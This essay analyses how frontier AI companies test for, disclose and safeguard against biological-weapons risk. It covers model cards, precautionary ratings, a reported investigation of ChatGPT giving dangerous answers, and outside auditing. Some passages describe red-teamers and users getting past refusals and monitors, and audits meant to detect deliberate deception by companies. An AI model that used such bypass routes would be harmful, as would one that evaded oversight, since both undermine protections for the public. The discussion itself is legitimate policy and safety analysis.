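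xAI disclosed a more worrying finding late. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and announced only in August that the model might have dangerous biological and chemical capabilities and needed safeguards, according to Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. The dates alone do not establish when xAI reached that conclusion, or whether it had safeguards in place before it announced them. But the public used Grok 4 for weeks without knowing that its developer considered it potentially dangerous.

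OpenAI also published its report on Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after launch. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post quotes the report's finding that the tool could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which OpenAI rated as medium risk. OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks and it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. That is a fair reason to run fewer tests but a weaker reason to publish nothing, since OpenAI could have made the argument in a page, with the biology scores that supported it.

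### Reports on the models of 2026

The 2026 reports from OpenAI and Anthropic address several of the criticisms of 2025. OpenAI also reports on some restricted models. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a biology model that only approved scientists, research institutes and government partners can use. OpenAI left out results from other fields, where it considered the model comparable to GPT-5.5, on which it was built.

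Google now publishes cards even for minor image and audio models. But Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists each one by the date of its latest update, so readers can't easily use it to check whether a card was ready at launch. Readers may also need several documents for one model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the card for its February 2026 model, refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation approach, and Google DeepMind's separate *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* covers the tests under the company's safety framework. This avoids repetition but makes changes in testing from one model to the next easier to miss. STREAM requires everything in one document to avoid that problem.

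Google DeepMind says its newest flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, is designed to refuse harmful requests without blocking legitimate scientific research. Readers would need test results to judge whether the design works.

Outside evaluators sometimes publish their own assessments. SecureBio released an assessment of OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.4 and disclosed that it had not systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards, so it was unsure whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

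In 2025, developers outside the United States published much less about their biology tests than American developers did, as Ho and Berg's review showed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists at least ten biological and chemical tests for Claude Opus 4 and none for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. McCaslin and colleagues consider reporting especially important for open-weight models like R1, because a developer usually cannot take back weights that people have downloaded.

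### What four companies disclosed about their safeguards

Once a developer says that its model may be dangerous, its case for releasing the model depends on its safeguards. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said this about their most powerful models. Stein-Perlman, who had earlier argued that the companies' test results did not support their safety claims, compared what they disclosed about their safeguards against misuse through their own services and against theft of the model weights.

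| Company | Protection against misuse through its service | Protection against theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outlined its classifiers and gave decent evidence that they were robust | Claimed to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but excluded many insiders |
| OpenAI | Gave a similar outline and evidence, though less strong | Claimed to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, without specifying which attackers it could stop |
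| Google DeepMind | Disclosed almost nothing, not even that classifiers blocked harmful answers | Claimed a fairly low level of security |
| xAI | Mentioned "filters" without describing them | Claimed to stop motivated attackers other than states, without giving evidence |

Companies need more evidence to support stronger claims. Stein-Perlman found Google DeepMind's security claim entirely credible without supporting evidence because it was so modest, but he thought the level of security it described was too low for a model with dangerous capabilities. He found xAI's claim very implausible, since few technology companies are as secure as xAI claimed to be and xAI had done nothing to show it was one of them.

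Anthropic's claim was more detailed, but it had a weak point. Its security standard did not cover insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman thought this might describe many employees, and that outside hackers could get in through their accounts. Anthropic had added the exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, and he presumed it could not have met the old version. He was guessing at Anthropic's motives, but the company had published enough for an outsider to notice the change and question it.

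xAI also reported that, even without its filters, Grok answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% when users tried to get around its refusals. Readers can't interpret the 1% without knowing which requests xAI counted as harmful and how hard the testers tried, and developers still have no common measure of safeguard strength. Stein-Perlman noted that Grok did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent, although he allowed that xAI might have made its safeguards narrow on purpose.

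### When details could help an attacker

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of what STREAM covers. Some results are hazardous in themselves, and a full account of the elicitation could show an attacker how to get the most from the model. Even a general warning can alert someone to an idea they had not considered. If test questions are published, later models may also learn the answers in training, which would make the test useless.

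The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* tries to separate these hazards from ordinary secrecy. The forum, the industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial of novices, drew up three tiers after discussions with experts:

- The public would get the research question, an outline of the methods, the participants' backgrounds, the models tested, example tasks, the main findings and the study's limitations.
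- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, would also get full threat scenarios, detailed methods and analysis, and the techniques that testers used to improve the model's performance.
- Only those who need it to manage the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency, would get specific weaknesses in a model, private datasets and the data used to train a model for biology tests.

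The experts disagreed on how much developers should publish about elicitation. Many favoured full disclosure. The forum placed the details in the second tier but suggested that developers could publish general principles and the number of hours they spent. Even that would help readers tell a serious attempt from a cursory one.

The right tier can also depend on the result. The forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, and that a developer whose model has crossed a threshold might publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is a good way to counter the incentive to find less risk. If a model cannot help an attacker, describing the test reveals little of use, so a developer that makes this claim to avoid stronger safeguards has the weakest excuse for keeping the test secret.

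But developers would apply the tiers themselves, and the forum allows them to withhold even the main findings if the results are sensitive enough. STREAM offers a check on that discretion. A developer can leave sensitive details out of its report without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body makes a public statement about them. Readers would then have to trust the independent body, but they would no longer rely only on the company selling the model.

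Many of the missing details would not help anyone build a weapon. Examples include the number of questions, the experts' average score and the number of days staff had to consider the results. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers could fill some gaps simply by summarising a benchmark's original paper.

### What readers can infer from a thin report

Developers leave out details even when they have no danger to hide. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a collection of reported benchmark results for AI models in general, shows that 78% of results lack at least one detail about the test setup, most commonly the maximum length of the model's answer. Staff often write model reports shortly before a launch, and a rushed team can easily leave such details out.

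A widely used reporting standard would make omissions more suspicious, because developers with nothing to hide would leave out less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of developers are hiding a worrying result, and that 90% of those publish thin reports. If 60% of the other developers also publish thin reports, seeing one should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that its developer is hiding such a result from 10% to only about 14%. If just 10% of the others did, the estimate should rise to 50%.

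No internal result has emerged that contradicts Google's public account of Gemini 2.5 Pro, nor any sign that Google ran a test and dropped it from the report after seeing the score. Either would be stronger evidence of concealment. Google's expanded model card openly described the model's growing knowledge of biology. But Google left out the expert scores, which made the results look more reassuring than they were, and this is a form of underreporting even if nobody intended it.

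## Evidence on whether commercial pressure changes decisions

Developers have a reason to find less biological risk and enough control over testing and reporting to act on it, but this does not show that any developer has done so. Direct evidence would tie a commercial concern to a particular decision. One example would be a message in which a manager cancels a study because the result might delay a launch, but no such message is public. The closest public evidence is a newspaper investigation of OpenAI, and its most serious claim is known only from a single second-hand sentence.

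### The Wall Street Journal investigation

The Wall Street Journal published its investigation on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). It reported that, starting in the summer of 2025, hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some had received detailed instructions. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) lists the newspaper's sources as current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, and policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. Experts in biology and terrorism who later read the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

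The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports three claims from the investigation that bear on commercial pressure. Executives told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Employees kept finding problematic answers after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI classed GPT-5 as high-risk that summer, then lowered its risk rating in the autumn.

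OpenAI told the newspaper that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. It also said that most of the requests concerned poisons. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, and the law did not require it to. It says it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible. The published summaries do not include a reply from OpenAI about the rating.

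The reported instruction is evidence of motive, since it shows that executives worried about the friction refusals cause. They cited health research rather than revenue, but health researchers are also customers. The instruction is weaker evidence that OpenAI accepted more danger in exchange for fewer refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company trained the model to give "safe completions", which answer a risky question in general terms but omit details that would help someone act on it. On difficult prompts from testers with relevant doctorates, GPT-5's reasoning version avoided an unsafe answer 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the older o3. At least on OpenAI's own tests, a model could refuse less bluntly and also be safer.

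OpenAI wrote in the same report that it had set its monitoring to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, even if this blocked some harmless ones. On a set of hard cases, the system that decides whether to block an answer caught 83.8% of the dangerous material, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. These settings seem inconsistent with an order to refuse less, unless executives gave the order later, perhaps after users complained. None of the summaries includes a date for the order.

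The dangerous answers that employees found are evidence about how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI had claimed at launch that users could not cause severe harm by the routes it had studied while the safeguards were running. It had some warning from its own testing. Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours looking for weaknesses and reported 46 possible ones, three of which included specific information that OpenAI considered useful for weapons development. OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked those three. FAR.AI, an outside tester, found a possible way past the monitoring, although it made the model's answers much worse. OpenAI released the model, disclosed these findings and promised to strengthen the system afterwards.

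The summaries don't establish which version of ChatGPT gave the dangerous answers. GPT-5 included a fast version for most questions and a slower reasoning version for harder ones, and OpenAI said its strictest monitoring covered only the reasoning versions. The summaries also don't compare the answers with what a user could have found in a library, so "deadly accurate" is a judgement about accuracy, not uplift. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* adds that OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the requests.

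In April 2026 the New York Times reported on worrying conversations between scientists and chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared examples from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and withheld others he considered too dangerous. Anthropic has been more willing than most developers to block biology questions, so a reluctance at OpenAI to refuse them cannot fully explain such answers.

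### What happened to GPT-5's rating

If OpenAI lowered a model's rating while staff were still finding dangerous answers, and had no new evidence to justify the change, that would be the strongest known sign of commercial pressure. Pearl, CybersecAsia and Business Today describe the same investigation as The Decoder but don't mention a lower rating. Their summaries are short and may have left it out, so this doesn't refute The Decoder's account, but readers have no second account to check its wording against.

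OpenAI made the summer rating public on the day it released GPT-5, announcing that it was treating the reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry. Business Today, however, presents the rating as a label from internal testing. OpenAI's public statements from the following months give no sign that it reversed the rating.

| Date | Model | What OpenAI published about its biology rating |
|---|---|---|
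| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution; the first OpenAI model to get this rating |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning version | High, as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that it met the definition |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1, fast and reasoning versions | "Continuing" to treat GPT-5.1 as High, with the corresponding safeguards |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast version | High; the first fast version that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity and biology |

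The November statement is the most relevant because OpenAI made it during the autumn in question. In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was doing for GPT-5.1 what it had done "for GPT-5 at launch". The words "at launch" leave open whether OpenAI later changed GPT-5's rating, but it would be odd to lower that rating and then describe the next model's High rating as a continuation.

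The report might refer to one version of the model. The November document covers both versions of GPT-5.1 and seems to rate both as High, yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls that later model the first fast version to be High in both biology and cybersecurity. Perhaps the November rating applied only to the reasoning version, or perhaps earlier fast versions were High in biology but not in cybersecurity. OpenAI may also have lowered an internal rating on another scale, such as the risk that remains with safeguards running. Or The Decoder may have condensed a more complicated passage into one misleading sentence.

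Any of these would fit the public documents better than a downgrade from High. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the date and scope of any change and the reason for it.

Even a real downgrade of GPT-5's rating could have been defensible. SecureBio tested GPT-5's reasoning version before release and found it about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had never treated as High. GPT-5 scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test and o3 scored 42.0%, and SecureBio's specialists found the two broadly similar when they questioned versions that did not refuse. An employee could have cited these results to argue either that GPT-5's rating should be lowered or that o3 should have been rated higher. Since the scores were compatible with both ratings, OpenAI would have had to choose on other grounds, which might have been caution, expert advice or business needs.

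A lower rating would endanger the public only if OpenAI also weakened the safeguards. OpenAI said it applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.1, and no account of the investigation describes OpenAI removing them from GPT-5.

### Restrictions without proof of danger

Some developers have restricted a model before they had proof that it was dangerous. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* mentions that Anthropic put new security measures in place for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These measures, which Anthropic's policy at the time called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), combined safeguards against weapons-related misuse with stronger protection for the model's weights. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that earlier models had crossed the threshold requiring these measures. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed it.

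OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for the user. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong safeguards. *Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, welcomed the classification as a significant step.

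These ratings led to real restrictions. OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning version never to give detailed, practical help with biology that could be used for either good or harm. OpenAI's description of the riskiest such work includes research on vaccines and medicines. It planned exceptions for vetted customers, but everyone else got only general answers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. Companies that always resolved doubt in favour of sales would not have imposed these restrictions.

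OpenAI's decision carried somewhat less commercial risk because Anthropic had already made a similar one. Google DeepMind and xAI had made similar announcements by August. The four companies may simply have reached similar capabilities at about the same time, but each announcement also made the next one less commercially risky.

A precautionary rating can also let a developer avoid measuring the danger. In the invented example used earlier, safeguards cost 10 and an accurate test costs 2. If the developer must add safeguards unless a test rules out danger, testing saves money on average only when the model has more than a 20% chance of being safe, because a 20% chance of saving 10 is worth 2, the cost of the test. A developer that is 90% sure its model is dangerous saves money on average by adding the safeguards without testing. If only a laboratory trial costing 6 could rule out danger,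 skipping it would save money on average even if the model had a 50% chance of being safe.

Users are just as protected at that threshold, because the safeguards are in place either way. But nobody learns how far past the threshold the model is, which developers need to know to judge whether it is approaching the next one. The GPT-5.1 document shows how little a precautionary rating can require. OpenAI carried over the High rating in one sentence and published no new biology scores. For cybersecurity, where it did not rate the model High, it cited tests on nearly finished versions. OpenAI had also reused ChatGPT agent's monitoring systems for GPT-5 without testing them further.

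A developer can also revise a precautionary rating more easily than one based on proof of danger. Because it never claimed to have shown that the model was dangerous, it can later relax the safeguards without contradicting itself. This is reasonable if new tests are reassuring, but a developer could use the lack of proof as an excuse when the real reason is that customers are impatient.

OpenAI gave up more in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision shows that the company will sometimes abandon a launch, but the concerns were not about biology, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to an ambiguous virology score.

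### The suspicion that developers exaggerate

Some critics think developers are biased towards overstating risk. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour. A month later, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that used its model, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused the company of spreading fear to get open-weight models regulated out of existence. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, had argued in 2023 that large technology companies were promoting fears of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI.

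None of these accusations concerned a particular biology test, but the same reasoning applies to such tests. A warning about weapons advertises how capable a model is, and if it leads to costly rules, a large company can afford to comply while a small rival may not be able to. The critics also have interests of their own, since Sacks invested in technology companies and Meta was giving away the weights of its models.

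OpenAI's conduct in June 2025 fits this suspicion fairly well. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI executives told Axios that they expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said he expected this of some successors to o3. The announcement made headlines before OpenAI had released any of those models. But it also gave governments and biologists notice, and a company that wanted to prepare the public for unpopular safeguards would have made the same announcement, so we can't determine OpenAI's motive from the announcement alone.

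Developers did not invent the concern that chatbots could increase biological risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes an early exercise, run by academics including Esvelt, in which chatbots named possible pandemic pathogens and offered advice on obtaining them within an hour. People then cited it as an example of how AI could help someone with no science background, and many reports followed. The exercise did not measure what the same people could have found without a chatbot. Esvelt has since consulted for both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. He also wants companies to restrict a broader range of biology to approved users, which would lose them customers.

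*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a careful, sceptical review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, argues that anyone who claims a model increases biological risk needs a sound account of how the harm would happen and a reliable way to test it. It examines research on language models that provide information or help with planning, and on specialised AI tools that help design biological materials. It finds the studies immature, often speculative and short on methodological detail, and concludes that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

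The reassuring part of that conclusion is out of date, because Peppin and colleagues wrote before o3, the Virology Capabilities Test and both of the mid-2025 novice trials. Their criticism of research methods has held up better, as the laboratory trial's wide margins of error show. But weak studies can overstate or understate the risk, so the review gives reason to be unsure how large the risk is, not evidence that developers inflate it. Several of the review's authors worked at Cohere, which sells language models and so has an interest in lighter regulation.

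Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted expensive restrictions, which developers that exaggerated their warnings only for publicity would be expected to avoid. Such developers would also be expected to make their test results sound more alarming than they were, but OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence about GPT-5, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold.

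A company can also overstate the danger of AI in general while understating the danger of its current product. Warnings about future models attract attention without requiring safeguards today, whereas finding that the current model is dangerous does require them. In June 2025 OpenAI warned about o3's successors while selling o3 without the High safeguards, and two months later SecureBio found the successor no more capable than o3 in biology. OpenAI may have had good reasons to expect a bigger jump. Even so, a company's warnings about future models do not show that it tests its current models honestly.

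### Motive, opportunity and conduct

Critics often conflate evidence that a developer wanted to find less risk, evidence that it was able to, and evidence that it did. An executive's reported remark can show only what the company wanted, and a policy clause only what it would be free to do.

OpenAI's policy change of April 2025 shows that a developer can shorten its own list of risks to test for before release. Besides adding the clause about rivals' safeguards, the company removed persuasion from that list, though it kept biology. This does not show bad faith. An independent safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly defined than weapons risks.

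| Evidence | What it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI executives' reported wish for fewer refusals | Motive | Second-hand and undated; the stated reason was health research |
| OpenAI's freedom to relax safeguards if a rival has weaker ones | Opportunity | OpenAI is not known to have used it for biology |
| Shorter testing time at OpenAI in 2025 | Conduct: less testing | Anonymous sources; haste explains it without any wish to avoid bad news |
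| Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Conduct: less disclosure | No sign that Google hid a worrying result |
| The reported lowering of GPT-5's rating | Conduct, if it happened | One second-hand sentence, in tension with OpenAI's own documents |
| Early restrictions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent | Conduct: more caution | Precaution can replace measurement, and rivals were moving the same way |

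There is strong evidence that AI developers have the motive and opportunity to under-test or underreport biological risk, and much of it comes from their own policies. There is less evidence that they have acted on that motive. Developers have tested in a hurry and published late, which makes it easier to miss or obscure a danger, but a company racing its competitors would hurry even if it didn't care what its biology tests found. Showing that fear of a bad result changed a decision would require a case where a developer treated similar evidence differently when more money was at stake, or a record of the reasons staff gave at the time. Even that record might include only the reasons staff thought would sound acceptable.

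### Which companies get examined

Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they publish so much. Because OpenAI published the scores, outsiders can point out that GPT-5 and o3 had similar scores but different ratings. They cannot make the same criticism of a developer that publishes no scores.

A count of known problems can be misleading because developers differ in how much they publish. Suppose one developer makes ten questionable decisions and publishes enough for outsiders to notice five, while another makes thirty and publishes enough for outsiders to notice only three. The second would appear to have the better record despite making three times as many questionable decisions.

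xAI's Grok 4 shows how the gap can arise. SecureBio tested it alongside GPT-5, and OpenAI published the results in its own model report. On the questions in the virology test that did not include images, Grok 4 scored 45.8%, almost the same as the 46.0% for GPT-5's reasoning version. Readers could therefore learn from a competitor's document in early August 2025 that Grok 4, on sale since July, was about as knowledgeable in virology as a model that OpenAI was restricting.

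A report of misuse at OpenAI, such as the dangerous conversations in the Wall Street Journal investigation, is partly a sign that OpenAI was monitoring its users. The company scans conversations with GPT-5's reasoning versions for signs of biological misuse and has experts review some of them. If a company never checked, its employees wouldn't know of such conversations and couldn't describe them to a journalist. Developers of open-weight models usually can't check, because people run those models on their own computers. The absence of similar reports about another developer is therefore not much reassurance.

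Journalists also need sources, and a large company in San Francisco with many former employees is easier to investigate than a small one, or one in a country where speaking to the press is dangerous. This bias makes the best-known American companies look worse than other companies.

Another bias makes every developer look better. Decisions to restrict a model become public, because users notice the restrictions and the company has reason to explain and advertise them. Outsiders know about the precautions for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Fable 5, but they cannot tell how many proposed biology studies managers turned down.

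## Testing and auditing by outsiders

Outsiders usually learn about a developer's biology studies only when the developer chooses to tell them. Outside evaluators can get around this by testing the model themselves, and auditors can do so by checking the developer's tests, records and claims against a standard. Some organisations do both jobs, but each job catches faults that the other misses.

### What a new test reveals and what records reveal

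An outside evaluator can expose a weak test by running a stronger one. OpenAI's o3 and o1 had tied in the company's version of the virology test, but SecureBio found a difference between them using a harder version, without needing any of OpenAI's internal documents.

Evaluators have much more trouble finding a result that a developer left out. Suppose a developer runs three laboratory studies, gets an alarming result from one and publishes the other two. An evaluator would have to think of the missing study, repeat it and wait months for the outcome. An auditor could find a record of the study in a budget, a list of approved projects or the minutes of a meeting. The same records could show whether the developer set its pass mark before it saw the score, whether any staff disputed the verdict, and how many proposals for studies managers rejected.

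Records have limits too. If a developer's staff tested a model with poor prompts but followed the company's procedure and filed every form, an auditor who checks only the paperwork will find nothing wrong with a score that is far too low. The auditor also has to know enough biology to notice when a study is missing from the records because nobody proposed it.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors both to check a company's claims against non-public records and to run their own tests. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, they found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. The few with more access mainly tested models and rarely looked at how companies made decisions. So outsiders have had very little chance of catching a suppressed result, though they have had some chance of catching a weak biology test.

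### The access that biology testing needs

An evaluator first needs a version of the model that does not refuse. Anyone who tested the public version of Fable 5 in June 2026 would have learned mainly that it blocked biology questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to switch a model's classifiers on and off, even for the most basic audit they propose. Developers can object that an attacker would want an unguarded model, and that each extra user might leak or steal something. This is a good reason not to hand over the weights, but a weaker reason to refuse a few named people a monitored account, since the weights then stay with the developer.

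Evaluators also need time before release to learn how to get good answers from a new model and to warn the developer while the launch can still be delayed. Each week of waiting costs the developer sales, but evaluators can shorten the delay by first testing earlier saved copies of the model, then rechecking the most worrying results on the final version.

Tool use matters in outside tests for the same reason as in the developer's own. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and think of new ways to probe a model. A virologist can't use much of this if the developer gives her only a chat window without tools and a low limit on daily questions. Brundage and colleagues ask for generous limits, enough computing power to repeat tests, and technical support. Developers are likely to complain that the support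 has to come from engineers who are busy preparing the launch.

With access to internal results, an outsider can compare what the developer found with what it published. Developers worry that sharing these results will create legal trouble or reveal trade secrets, especially if the auditor also works for a rival. An auditor can reduce the risk to trade secrets by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and publishing only conclusions. METR has done something similar by reading the unredacted version of a safety document, which allowed it to tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Biology reports would benefit from the same kind of review, because readers cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or only embarrassed the company.

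Interviews can reveal how staff really made a decision. The minutes may show that a panel approved a verdict on a model's biological risk, while a panel member remembers having one evening to read the evidence. A developer may object that interviews take up staff time and that a careless remark can mislead an outsider, and it may therefore want to choose the interviewees. It would be unlikely to choose an employee who argued against the verdict, even though that employee would be among the most useful people to interview.

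Testing for biological risk also creates a security problem, because an evaluator's notes may contain answers that would help someone build a weapon, and a small non-profit may protect them less well than the developer would. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on site or on monitored devices, and that different auditors see different parts of the work. Companies considering a merger already share secrets in a similar way, through isolated digital rooms.

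The developer should not be able to see the tests either, or it could train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that hides each side's secrets from the other, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use. The *Singapore Consensus* on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still lists secure access for independent third parties as a problem for researchers to work on.

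If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should assume the worst, as auditors in other fields do. This would restore some of the pressure to disclose that Grossman described with his boxes of apples. A reader who sees no result can't tell whether a study exists, but an auditor who asks for a particular file and doesn't get it can report that the developer refused.

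### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from a few weeks of testing a chatbot to permanent inspection of a whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to help readers tell these audits apart. They also give cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
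| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, with classifiers on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings; test logs, decision records and interviews across the company | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment |
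| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

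Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They do not think the third and fourth are feasible yet.

For biology, the important step is from the first level to the second. At the first level, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value and may miss a capability that only skilled elicitation would bring out. They could therefore fail to detect both under-testing and underreporting. At the second level, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check whether it published only the favourable results. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

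The fee is not a serious obstacle for a leading developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Delay and exposed secrets would probably cost it more than the fee. For a small developer, the fee would be a noticeable expense, which is one argument for requiring less of companies whose models are far behind the best.

A favourable audit can also mislead people who read too much into it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may examine a company's safest product and miss a riskier one, or examine a safeguard that the company later changes. A test of Fable 5's safeguards would have revealed little about those of Mythos 5, and any audit of the original biology classifier would have become obsolete when Anthropic introduced a new one in August. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically after such a material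 change.

### What outsiders have found about biology

SecureBio has produced some of the clearest public evidence. It found that GPT-5 was about as capable in virology as o3, but OpenAI rated GPT-5 High and not o3. OpenAI was unexpectedly more cautious about the new model than a comparison of scores required.

Outsiders have had some influence on safeguards as well. OpenAI promised to strengthen GPT-5's biology monitoring after FAR.AI found a possible way past it. OpenAI also invited outsiders to review drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. They criticised the work and recommended changes, drawing partly on unpublished material about training the model to be more dangerous. The review was closer to an audit than a test, and it was well timed, because OpenAI could not have recalled the weights once they were published.

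Governments can contribute knowledge of real weapons programmes that private evaluators lack. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field, the UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had substantially less. The British institute publishes more than most government testers, but even its disclosures are limited. As a result, outsiders can seldom tell whether a government's biology result agreed with the developer's or led to a change.

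Some of this secrecy is necessary. A government could still publish whether it agreed with the developer's verdict, whether it had enough time and access to judge, and whether the developer fixed the problems the government reported, without describing those problems.

There are also very few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety testing of advanced AI, and they also have to cover computer security, deception and other risks. METR employed between 21 and 50 people, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, had 15 to 20. Testing for biological risk requires people who understand both language models and laboratory work. There would not be enough of them to audit every developer thoroughly, even if every developer agreed to it.

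In October 2026, Britain announced an extra £120 million for testing and research at the AI Security Institute, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The same package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which, judging by its name, may test models for biological risk.

According to the government's description, reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will first work on detecting biological threats early and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The description does not list model testing among the lab's tasks. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits along with access to its models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research. The lab's work might reduce the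 damage from an attack, but it will not show whether a developer's biology test was sound. If the government later asked the lab to test models, it would be judging companies that had supplied up to two-thirds of its initial support.

### Legal protection for evaluators

Evaluators can run some useful tests without the developer's cooperation, but they may need protection from the developer. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith safety research. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports their concern that rules against misuse were discouraging research, because people who tested a model's limits feared losing their accounts or facing legal action.

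Outside testing is especially hard in biology because, to find out whether a safeguard would stop a weapon-maker, a tester has to ask what a weapon-maker would ask. The developer's monitors may then ban the tester's account, as they should if the user really is dangerous. The developer could give the tester an approved account, but this would spoil some tests, such as a test of whether the company notices suspicious behaviour across several accounts, because the company would already know which accounts to ignore.

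Bommasani, Singer and colleagues make the broader case for such protection in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested from a group of academic experts. Under their "trust but verify" approach, policymakers would draw on companies' expertise, because companies know their own systems best, but would also verify their claims, because the industry has no settled norms of transparency and is opaque in important areas. They write that governments regulated consumer products and energy better when they combined companies' knowledge with independent checks of safety claims. They recommend legal protection for both outside evaluators and whistleblowers, to bring out information that companies would not volunteer. They do not endorse any particular bill.

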